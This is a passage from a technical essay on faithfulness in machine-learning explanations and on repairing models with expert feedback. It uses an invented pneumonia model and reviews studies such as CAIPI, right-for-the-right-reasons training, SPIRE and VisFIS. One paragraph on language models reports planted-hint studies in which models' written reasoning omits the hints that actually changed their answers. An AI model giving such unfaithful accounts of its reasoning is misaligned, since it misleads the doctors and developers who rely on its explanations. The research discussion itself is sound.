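That condition protects patient A's doctor. Every counterfactual for A has to change the scanner, and changing only the scanner has the lowest score, 1 + λ, so the doctor sees the real cause. The condition gives less protection to a healthy person with clear lungs who was scanned on a fixed scanner and whose output is "no pneumonia". Adding an opacity would change the output with a score of 1, and switching to a portable scanner would change it with a score of 1 + λ. With any λ above 0, KICE reports only the opacity. That report is true, but it omits that switching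 scanners would also have changed the output.

Jeyasothy and colleagues compared KICE with a method that finds the nearest counterfactual regardless of what the user knows, and with one that may change only features familiar to the user. On breast cancer data, the nearest counterfactuals had an average squared change of 8.82, of which 7.27 fell on unfamiliar features. KICE's average was 10.74, but only 1.25 of that fell on unfamiliar features. The method limited to familiar features averaged 22.42 and found no counterfactual for 11% of the cases. It also found none for 20% of the cases in an artificial dataset, but it found one for every case in the house price data.

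Other methods ask users what they could change. In *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo, 2024), a loan applicant chooses which features can change and sets a range for each, such as how far their income could rise. The software changes one, two or three features at a time within those ranges and runs the model on each altered case until the output changes. It rejects altered cases that don't resemble the training data.

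The researchers tested this on 50 loan cases with five simulated levels of flexibility. At the strictest level, each number could rise by only 20% of its typical spread, and at the loosest by 100%. The version that changes three features found a usable counterfactual for 60% of cases at the strictest level and 96% at the loosest. Under the same limits, DiCE, an established method, found one for 30% and 56%. Two methods that didn't build in the limits never exceeded 20%, but the comparison is hardly fair because success required staying within those limits.

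Neither study involved any users. Jeyasothy and colleagues treated the features in a small decision tree as the user's "knowledge", and Suffian and colleagues calculated the limits from the data. Studies in this field commonly leave users out. According to *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), researchers mostly rely on intuition when they claim that their counterfactuals are plausible or helpful. The two studies show that software can keep an explanation within given limits, but not that doing so helps people understand the model better.

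### When the expert's agreement hides the fault

Agreement with human expectations is a standard goal for explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the properties they should have. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects that this goal penalises faithful explanations of faulty models.

Suppose that 250 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have portable scans and that 75 of those 250 have pneumonia. The model outputs "pneumonia" for all 250 and is wrong about 175 of them. While the screen shows "portable scanner", doctors can see a reason to question each of these outputs. If a designer responds to their complaints by changing the text to "signs of infection", the complaints may stop, but the model will still be wrong about the same 175 patients. The hospital will also lose the clue that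 might have led someone to compare portable scans with fixed ones.

The 2022 framework from Suffian and colleagues risks this outcome when it answers an expert's veto of a wrong output with a revised explanation. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) uses the same kind of disagreement to train the model, penalising explanations that conflict with prior knowledge, so the model changes along with its explanations.

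Radulovic and colleagues chose not to correct for bias in BELLA, so if a model is biased, its explanations will reflect that bias. They consider this a strength because users can then see the bias. They write that it would be "disastrous" to correct the explanations and give the impression that the model has no such bias.

Their warning is sound, but leaving a bias uncorrected doesn't guarantee that users will see it. BELLA keeps its explanations simple by dropping features that largely duplicate others or add little to the fit. If nearly all portable scans came from intensive care, BELLA might leave out the scanner just because the two features overlap. When Radulovic and colleagues ran BELLA on simple models whose five most important features they knew, it recovered 85.12% of those features on average.

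Anyone who controls the explanations can change them without changing any output, so a more agreeable explanation is not evidence of a better model.

In *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, Sevastjanova and El-Assady describe how readers can form a false picture of a language model. These models learn patterns that often differ from people's intuitions about language. When an explanation has gaps or clashes with what readers expect, they argue, readers make up reasons for the model's behaviour and may mistake these for understanding. To prevent this, an explanation has to be faithful and complete, and take account of the reader's existing ideas.

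In their scheme, a faithful explanation leads to understanding if it fits the reader's ideas or the reader is willing to change them. Otherwise, the reader starts to rationalize. An unfaithful explanation misleads readers who accept it, while sceptical readers avoid the false belief but learn nothing about the model.

The scheme works poorly when an unfaithful explanation already seems natural to the reader. "Lung opacity" for patient A fits what a doctor believes about pneumonia, so a doctor who hasn't checked the film has no belief to change and little reason to be sceptical. A designer who adjusts explanations until experts agree will produce many cases like this. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) also warns that users can come to believe the model follows a rationale it doesn't.

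It also matters which of the reader's ideas should change. A doctor who reads "portable scanner" should revise their idea of how the model works, but not their idea of what pneumonia looks like. Sevastjanova and El-Assady recommend occasionally asking readers questions to check what they have understood. They argue from a thought experiment, not a user study, although they cite experiments in which even random heatmaps increased people's trust in a model's predictions.

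### What an explanation may leave out

An explanation can be chosen for its audience and still be faithful. Every explanation of a large model leaves something out, and Sevastjanova and El-Assady ask for completeness but accept that it may sometimes be impossible. They cite a survey by Tim Miller, which found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* adds that the right balance between the two properties depends on how people will use the explanation.

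*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) supports explanations that adapt to the user and the context, but lists plausibility as only one of five quality criteria. One expert interviewed for the study warned that a false explanation could be especially dangerous in medicine.

Reviewers need a way to tell a harmless omission from a misleading one. An omission is harmless if a reader who takes the rest of the explanation at face value would still predict the model's output correctly in the cases that matter for their decision. For patient A, the film already shows that the lungs are clear, so the remaining factors are the scanner and the fever.

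| Patient A with… | Score | Model's output | Prediction from "portable scanner" (fever omitted) | Prediction from "fever" (scanner omitted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a portable scan and a fever | 1.2 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| a portable scan and no fever | 1.0 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
| a fixed scan and a fever | −0.8 | No pneumonia | No pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| a fixed scan and no fever | −1.0 | No pneumonia | No pneumonia | No pneumonia |

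A reader who isn't told about the fever still gets all four cases right, but one who isn't told about the scanner gets only two right, which is no better than guessing. The designer may therefore leave out the fever but not the scanner, even though the patient does have a fever and a doctor would find "fever" more natural.

The answer can depend on how the hospital uses the scores. If it used them to decide which patients a radiologist sees first, the fever could move patient A ahead of someone with a score of 1.1, and the explanation would have to mention the fever.

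This condition requires more than a true explanation. KICE's counterfactual for the healthy person does not meet it if the reader needs to know whether the scanner matters, because "an opacity would have changed the output" suggests that a different scanner would not have. An example from Martens and colleagues also fails. A bank tells a woman that she would have been approved with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan, but not that the model would have approved her if she had been a man. The stated counterfactual is true, but anyone relying on it would wrongly predict a refusal for a man with the same application.

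*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* argues against pursuing plausibility at all, on the grounds that people who ask for an explanation want to understand how the model reached its decision, not to be persuaded that the decision is correct, even when it is. This objection applies most strongly to choosing features because experts will accept them, and less to shortening an explanation without changing the reader's predictions.

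### Explaining the error instead of defending the output

Once someone has confirmed that an output is wrong, a new explanation can describe the error. For patient A, it could read: "The output was 'pneumonia' because the scan was portable. The film shows clear lungs. With a fixed scan, the output would have been 'no pneumonia'." The first and last sentences come from rerunning the model, and the middle one comes from the radiologist.

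The original explanation for Patient B was faithful, but it left out what the doctor most needed to know. A better one would be: "The output was 'pneumonia' because of a lung opacity. The opacity came from heart failure, and the model has no input that distinguishes heart failure from infection." This would give doctors a reason to check the heart when they see the same output for another patient.

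If a text generator that writes reasons for labels is given only the corrected label, it will tend to write reasons for "no pneumonia" without mentioning what went wrong. Someone has to supply the results of the tests as well as the diagnosis. The hospital should keep the original output and explanation on file, because a developer will need them to look for other patients with the same error.

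## When is a revised model the right response, and how is it done?

A doctor who overrides the output for patient A corrects one diagnosis, but the model will produce the same output for the next portable scan. Whether the hospital should also change the model depends on how often the error recurs, how much harm it does, whether anyone knows its cause and what new errors the change would bring.

In the hospital example, 250 of 1,000 patients have portable scans, and 75 of those 250 have pneumonia. Suppose 100 of the 250 films show an opacity, including those from 60 of the 75 patients with pneumonia. If a developer sets the scanner's weight to 0, the output depends on the opacity alone.

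| 250 portable scans | False alarms | Missed cases of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 175 | 0 |
| Scanner weight set to 0 | 40 | 15 |

The change prevents 135 false alarms but causes 15 missed cases, whereas the original model missed no cases on portable scans. The change reduces total harm only if a missed case is less than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

Restricting use is quicker than retraining, and the hospital could do it before anyone understood the cause. It could withhold the output for every portable scan, and doctors would lose nothing, because an output that is the same for all these patients can't help tell them apart. Serious harm is therefore a reason to restrict use at once, but not to retrain immediately, since a developer who doesn't know the cause may train the same fault into the new model.

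For patient B, neither restricting the output nor changing the weights works well. No input identifies the patients whose opacity comes from the heart, so the hospital would have to withhold the output for everyone with an opacity. To get B right by changing the opacity's weight alone, a developer would have to lower it from 1.5 to 0.8 or less, and then no patient with a fixed scan would get the output "pneumonia". If heart failure rarely causes this error, it is better to override the output and remind doctors to check the heart.

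A rule placed on top of the model is another temporary measure. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, describe a system in which experts edit rules that summarise a model, and software applies the edits to the model's outputs without retraining it. They call this a "band-aid" because the results get worse once the experts' rules differ too much from the underlying model.

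### Learning from corrected explanations

If the hospital does retrain the model, a corrected label for patient A tells the training software that the output was wrong, but not which input was to blame. In explanatory interactive learning, the expert can supply that information too. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced the approach with a method called CAIPI, which repeats five steps:

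1. **Query.** The software selects an unlabelled case, often one about which the model is uncertain.
2. **Output.** The current model classifies the case.
3. **Explanation.** An explanation method shows which features contributed. Teso and Kersting used LIME.
4. **Correction.** An expert corrects the label, the explanation or neither.
5. **Retraining.** The software adds the corrected case to the training data and trains the model again.

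The cycle ends when the model is good enough or the budget for expert time runs out.

In the fourth step, the expert's response depends on the case. If the model is right for the right reasons, no correction is necessary. If it is wrong for the wrong reasons, the expert supplies the correct label. If it is right for the wrong reasons, the expert marks the features that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant. The pneumonia patient with a portable scan, an opacity and a fever illustrates the last case, because the output is correct but the scanner contributed most to it.

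CAIPI has no case for a model that is wrong for good reasons. Teso and Kersting write that the explanation of a wrong output is "necessarily wrong", but patient B is a counterexample, because that output came from a real opacity. The claim could be defended if "wrong" meant only that the explanation fails to establish the truth, but that would not give the expert anything to correct. CAIPI's correction is a list of features that the expert considers irrelevant, and for patient B that list is empty. A doctor who marked the opacity as irrelevant anyway would be training the model to ignore its best evidence.

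Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, soften the claim. They still treat the explanation of a wrong output as wrong, but acknowledge that it may give some indication of why the output was wrong. Neither version requires the expert to act on the explanation. That wastes useful information in patient A's case, where the explanation, "portable scanner", identifies the fault. A developer using the method should ask for both corrections in such cases.

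### Two ways to use a correction

CAIPI turns a correction into extra training examples. Teso and Kersting call these counterexamples, but they are different from the counterexamples that refute an explanation. The software copies the case, changes the feature that the expert marked as irrelevant and keeps the label. For the pneumonia patient with all three features, the copy has a fixed scan and is still labelled "pneumonia".

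In a linear model, it is easy to see why this works. If training gives the original and the copy the same score, then:

scanner weight × 1 + everything else = scanner weight × 0 + everything else

This is true only if the scanner's weight is 0. Real training doesn't force the two scores to be equal, so the copies push the weight towards 0 but may not bring it all the way there. The copy in this example has the same inputs as patient B, so the repair for the scanner also pushes the model further towards the wrong output for B.

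Schramowski and colleagues trained and tested a network on 70,000 small pictures of clothing. Each had a patch in one corner whose shade matched the label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, the network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. One counterexample for each training picture raised this to 82%, and three raised it to 85%. A simulated expert supplied complete and correct feedback on every training picture, so corrections from real people would probably achieve less.

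The other way to use a correction is to change what training tries to minimise. Schramowski and colleagues adapt the "right for the right reasons" loss, which Ross and colleagues had introduced earlier. It is the sum of three terms:

right answers = −Σₙ Σₖ cₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ

right reasons = λ₁ Σₙ Σd (Aₙd × ∂/∂hₙd Σₖ cₖ log ŷₙₖ)²

small parameters = λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is large when the model gives the true label a low probability. For training case n and possible label k, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the true label and 0 otherwise, ŷₙₖ is the model's probability for k, and cₖ gives extra weight to rare labels.

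The second term penalises reliance on anything the expert has ruled out. Aₙd is 1 where the expert marked part d of the case as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how much the model's log-probabilities would change if that part changed slightly. In the original loss, the parts are the model's inputs. Schramowski and colleagues instead use positions in the network's last convolutional layer (h), which serves as a coarse map of the image. λ₁ sets the penalty's strength, and Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the first two terms similar in size.

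The third term keeps the model's parameters, θ, small, which is a common way to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The weight λ₂ sets the term's strength.

The table applies the first two terms to the pneumonia patient with all three features. It uses the original version of the loss, with c and λ₁ equal to 1.

| Scanner weight | Probability of "pneumonia" | Right answers | Right reasons | Sum |
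|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.937 | 0.065 | 3.056 | 3.121 |
| 0 | 0.668 | 0.403 | 0 | 0.403 |

The penalty in the first row is ((1 − 2 × 0.937) × 2)². Judged by the first term alone, the model does better with the scanner, because the scanner makes it more confident in a correct output. Adding the penalty reverses this, so training can act on the fault even in a case where the fault caused no error.

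### A network that looked at the gel

Schramowski and colleagues then applied the loss to a problem in plant science: distinguishing healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. They placed discs cut from the leaves on agar, a nutrient gel, and took both colour images and hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths of light.

On the hyperspectral images, a network reached 99% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on healthy and infected samples. This was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Saliency maps showed that the network identified infected samples by the gel around them, which reflected light differently from the gel around healthy ones.

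A plant physiologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction, so the researchers penalised reliance on anything outside the leaf. They had no images without the misleading gel, so they also tested the hyperspectral network on images whose background they had replaced with an average colour.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, unchanged | 99% | 95% |
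| Colour, unchanged | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average of the backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The lower accuracy on unchanged images doesn't count against the repair, because the gel still indicated the answer in those images. The last row is the best evidence for the repair. Without the gel, the original network did no better than guessing, while the corrected network was still 82% accurate. The corrected network's saliency maps also marked the leaf spots.

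The correction worked less well on the colour images, where the researchers couldn't completely stop the network from using the background. They suggest that much of the useful evidence lies outside the wavelengths a colour image records. When an expert tells a model what to ignore, the images must also contain better evidence for it to use.

The effect of corrections also depends on the type of model. Teso and Kersting trained two classifiers on coloured patterns that fitted two rules equally well, and used corrections to steer them towards one rule. The corrections clearly shifted the classifier designed to rely on few features, but had little effect on the one that spread its weight over many.

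### Finding a cue and balancing the data

In the plant study, an expert had to recognise the fault in saliency maps. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) introduces SPIRE, which instead searches for faults by removing one kind of object from pictures and counting how often the output for another kind changes. Hiding the people in pictures with both people and tennis rackets changed the network's output for "tennis racket" 63% of the time. The network found 86.6% of the rackets in pictures with people, but only 41.2% of those in pictures without people.

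SPIRE then edits the training data until the cue no longer predicts the label. In one of the paper's examples, 90 of 200 pictures contain both the object and the cue, 90 contain neither, 10 contain only the object and 10 contain only the cue. SPIRE adds 80 edited pictures to each of the two small groups. All four groups then have 90 pictures, so the cue is equally common with and without the object.

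Editing pictures can create a new spurious cue. If a developer covers people with grey boxes only in pictures of tennis rackets, the network can learn that a grey box means a racket. Where possible, SPIRE therefore makes equal numbers of edited pictures with and without the target object.

The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as the model finds more of the right objects with fewer false alarms. The balanced score estimates performance where the cue does not help.

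| Task | Original data, before and after | Balanced, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 29 patterns fixed together | 64.1 → 63.7 | 46.2 → 47.3 |
| Runways and streets, with aeroplanes as the cue | 95.0 → 92.8 | 48.9 → 83.2 |
| Skin lesions, with coloured stickers as the cue | 78.3 → 78.8 | 71.0 → 76.4 |

The runway result is impressive, although the improvement varied considerably between training runs. The gain for everyday objects is small. The average difference between pictures with and without the cue fell by 14% for objects the network missed and by 28% for objects it wrongly reported, so much of the reliance on the cue remained. The skin lesion result is less certain because the researchers had too few real pictures of malignant lesions with stickers and had to use edited ones in the test.

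Like other tests of reliance, SPIRE would flag both the opacity and the scanner in the pneumonia model, so a radiologist would still have to say which one to remove.

### Editing a model that is its own explanation

Some models are simple enough for an expert to change directly. Weld (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, recounts work by Caruana and colleagues on a model that predicted a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The model had the form:

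risk score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature affects the score, and each fᵢⱼ shows how a pair of features affects it. Doctors can look at every curve. Because the curves are the model itself, they show accurately how it produces the score, although a reader may still misunderstand them.

One term in the model lowered the predicted risk of death for patients with a history of asthma. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and concluded that these patients probably did better because they received prompt, intensive treatment. The model was accurate on its test data, but it would have badly underestimated the risk for a patient with asthma who had not had that treatment.

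Weld describes two repairs. An expert can set the asthma term to zero, or redraw the curve for a feature with more than two values. A developer can instead add an input that records whether a lung specialist has seen the patient recently, then retrain the model. The asthma term would then probably show a higher risk, as doctors expect.

Setting the term to zero is quick, but unlike the new input, it doesn't deal with the cause of the error. It makes the model treat asthma as harmless, which is also wrong. The fix also might not last if someone later retrained the model without asthma. Weld points out that learning algorithms use the available features as stand-ins for missing ones, so a related feature, such as an asthma drug, might take asthma's place.

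Experts also need to investigate a surprising curve before they edit it, because it may reflect something real. The same model showed a sudden drop in risk for patients over 100, and Weld suggests that these patients may receive more aggressive care.

Concept-based models allow the same kind of editing in part of a complex model. Teso and colleagues explain that one module turns the raw input into concepts that people can name, and a second, more transparent module combines them into an output. A concept-based model can list a red sports car, its type and its colour separately, where a saliency map could only highlight the car.

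Suppose the first module reports an opacity in a patient with clear lungs, a fever and a fixed scan. The radiologist can change the opacity from 1 to 0, which lowers the score from 0.7 to −0.8. That corrects this output, but a developer must retrain the first module to prevent the same mistake in other patients. This kind of correction wouldn't help patient B, whose opacity is real. The first module is also usually a network that nobody can read, so its "opacity" concept could depend partly on the scanner.

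### When the inputs can't separate two patients

The invented model can be edited in the same way, and the scanner's weight is the obvious thing to change. The table compares patients A and B with two others who have the same three inputs but do have pneumonia. In the last column, the developer has also added a blood test for infection and chosen new weights:

score = −2 + 1.5 × lung opacity + 0.2 × fever + 2 × positive blood test

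| Patient | Original score | Scanner weight set to 0 | Blood test added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient A**, no pneumonia | 1.2, wrong | −0.8, right | −1.8, right |
| Same inputs as A, has pneumonia | 1.2, right | −0.8, wrong | 0.2, right |
| **Patient B**, no pneumonia | 0.7, wrong | 0.7, wrong | −0.3, right |
| Same inputs as B, has pneumonia | 0.7, right | 0.7, right | 1.7, right |

Setting the scanner's weight to 0 corrects the output for patient A but makes the model miss pneumonia in the other patient with the same inputs. The model is still wrong about two of the four patients. Because the patients in each pair have the same inputs, new weights, more training data or a more careful correction of the explanation could not reduce the number of errors.

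The blood test separates them, assuming it is positive for both patients with pneumonia and negative for A and B. Real tests are less reliable. The new model would also output "pneumonia" for someone with a fever, clear lungs and an infection elsewhere in the body, so the developer would have to check for that error before replacing the old model.

### A corrected explanation with the same reliance

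Training on explanations assumes that the explanations are faithful, as Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge. If they aren't, the training may change the explanation while the model still relies on the cue.

This can happen even with the "right for the right reasons" loss. Suppose that training replaces the term 2 × scanner in the original invented model with:

2 × (3x² − 2x³)

Here x is the value for the scanner. The term is still 0 for a fixed scan and 2 for a portable one, so every patient gets the same score as before. But the term's slope is 12x(1 − x), which is 0 at both values. The penalty depends on the slope, so it disappears. An explanation based on slopes no longer includes the scanner, although Patient A's output is still "pneumonia".

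The example is contrived, but tests with replaced backgrounds show the loss can reduce real reliance. Schramowski and colleagues provide weaker evidence, from a network that had learned to recognise horses from a source tag in the corner of the picture. After correction, the saliency maps no longer marked the tag and accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Both changes are consistent with a successful repair, but removing the tag from the pictures would have tested this more directly.

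### Irrelevant corrections that helped as much

A repair can also improve a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to the correction. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. These models often guess from the wording of the question. The researchers used a dataset where the usual answers differ between training and testing, so these guesses fail.

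Two methods, HINT and SCR, train a model to respond to the parts of a picture that people consider relevant. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with irrelevant parts and with random ones. The table shows accuracy on the test questions.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

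Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra training made the models forget their habitual guesses, so the improvement evidently didn't come from using the right parts of the image. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between about 70% and 76%. A crude penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero worked about as well as the extra training. On a dataset where the old guesses were still useful, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy.

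*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) showed that human guidance can improve a model's accuracy. The method trains a model to answer from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when it sees only unimportant regions, to ignore changes in those regions, and to produce explanations that resemble people's. On computer-generated pictures whose mix of answers differed from the one in training, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 43.8%. With random guidance, it fell to 33.3%. Training on randomly chosen parts of each picture, without human guidance, raised accuracy to 39.1%, so some of the gain did not depend on that guidance.

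Ying and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to be right when its explanation resembled a person's, but only if the explanation was faithful. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a right answer rose from about 12.5% for those least like people's to about 90% for those most like them. For unfaithful explanations, resemblance made almost no difference.

The paper suggests that its method works by making faithful explanations more like people's. The trained model was more accurate than the untreated one, but it scored lower on the overall measure of resemblance, at 22.67 compared with 28.82. The cause of the improvement is therefore less clear than the paper suggests.

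### Vision-language and language models

Ying and colleagues also tested LXMERT, an early vision-language model pretrained on large collections of pictures and text. Its accuracy on the shifted questions rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%. A more capable model may have less to gain from this kind of correction, although one comparison isn't enough to establish that.

Some of the older methods transfer better than others to the large models of 2025 and 2026. A penalty on gradients requires access to the model's internal parameters, which a hospital using a commercial model usually lacks. Correcting a written explanation is riskier, because studies with planted hints found that models' reasoning often omits the hints that changed their answers. If the scanner influenced patient A's diagnosis but the explanation cites only the fever, the doctor won't know to mark the scanner as irrelevant. Training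 the model on better-written reasons might then improve the text without changing the diagnosis.

Counterexamples should transfer better because they specify the right output, not the right explanation. A developer could train a language model on pairs of patient records that have the same confirmed diagnosis and differ only in whether a referring doctor's note says "probable pneumonia". But retraining a general-purpose model to fix one fault could affect its many other uses, so the developer would have to test much more than pneumonia diagnosis.

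### What giving feedback does to the reviewer

All these methods need people to keep correcting the model, which may lower their trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked 153 people to review a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. Some corrected the boxes and believed the system was learning from their corrections. Others only said whether each result was right. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not its accuracy improved during the study.

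A follow-up by the same researchers, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), supports this less strongly than its abstract claims. It combined some of the earlier data with data from new participants, for a total of 107 people. The differences in trust and estimated accuracy were not statistically significant. People who corrected boxes did view the system's change over time more negatively, although its accuracy was always 80%.

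Honeycutt and colleagues found no such negative effect when the task was to choose the words that best showed a text's topic. People thought the system was improving, although it wasn't. The researchers suggest that correcting obvious mistakes makes them more memorable, while choosing words feels more like adapting the system to one's own way of thinking. These studies didn't involve doctors, and a doctor who marks a scanner as irrelevant may be partly correcting a mistake and partly adapting the system.

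Lower trust isn't necessarily bad if the model is unreliable. Schramowski and colleagues found that people trusted a simulated model less when its predictions were right but its explanations were wrong, which is a sensible reaction to a model like the pneumonia one. The greater problem is that people's impressions of whether the system had improved didn't match its actual performance, so a hospital can't use doctors' opinions to judge whether a repair has worked.

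Teso and colleagues list "always honoring feedback" among the principles for such systems, because people may stop correcting a model if their corrections have no effect. But experts are sometimes wrong, and training on every correction would add their mistakes to the model. A hospital could instead tell experts what happened to each correction and retrain only on those that someone has confirmed.

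### Checking the repair

The first check is to switch the cue and rerun the new model. For patient A, changing the scanner from portable to fixed should no longer change the output. The developer should repeat this check for many patients, including some whose outputs were right before the repair, and compare the scores as well as the outputs.

A model can pass this check by learning to recognise edited images, so the developer also needs real cases with confirmed diagnoses that were not used in the repair. Plumb and colleagues test their models on unedited pictures wherever they can, and compare results across the four combinations of object and cue being present or absent. For the pneumonia model, the developer would compare portable with fixed scans separately for patients with and without pneumonia. A single accuracy figure could obscure the 15 missed cases because the repair also prevented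 135 false alarms.

To test whether the expert's correction caused an improvement, the developer can repeat the training with random corrections, as Shrestha and colleagues did. If random corrections improve the model just as much, the model may still be worth using, but the doctors' knowledge of the scanner didn't cause the improvement.

Measures of whether a model uses the right evidence can't replace these tests. Ying and colleagues tried to predict how well about 100 models would perform on shifted data. Ordinary test accuracy had a correlation of 0.863 with that performance. Adding three "right reason" measures did not improve the correlation, which was 0.852. The developer has to test the repaired pneumonia model on another hospital's patients to learn how it will perform there.
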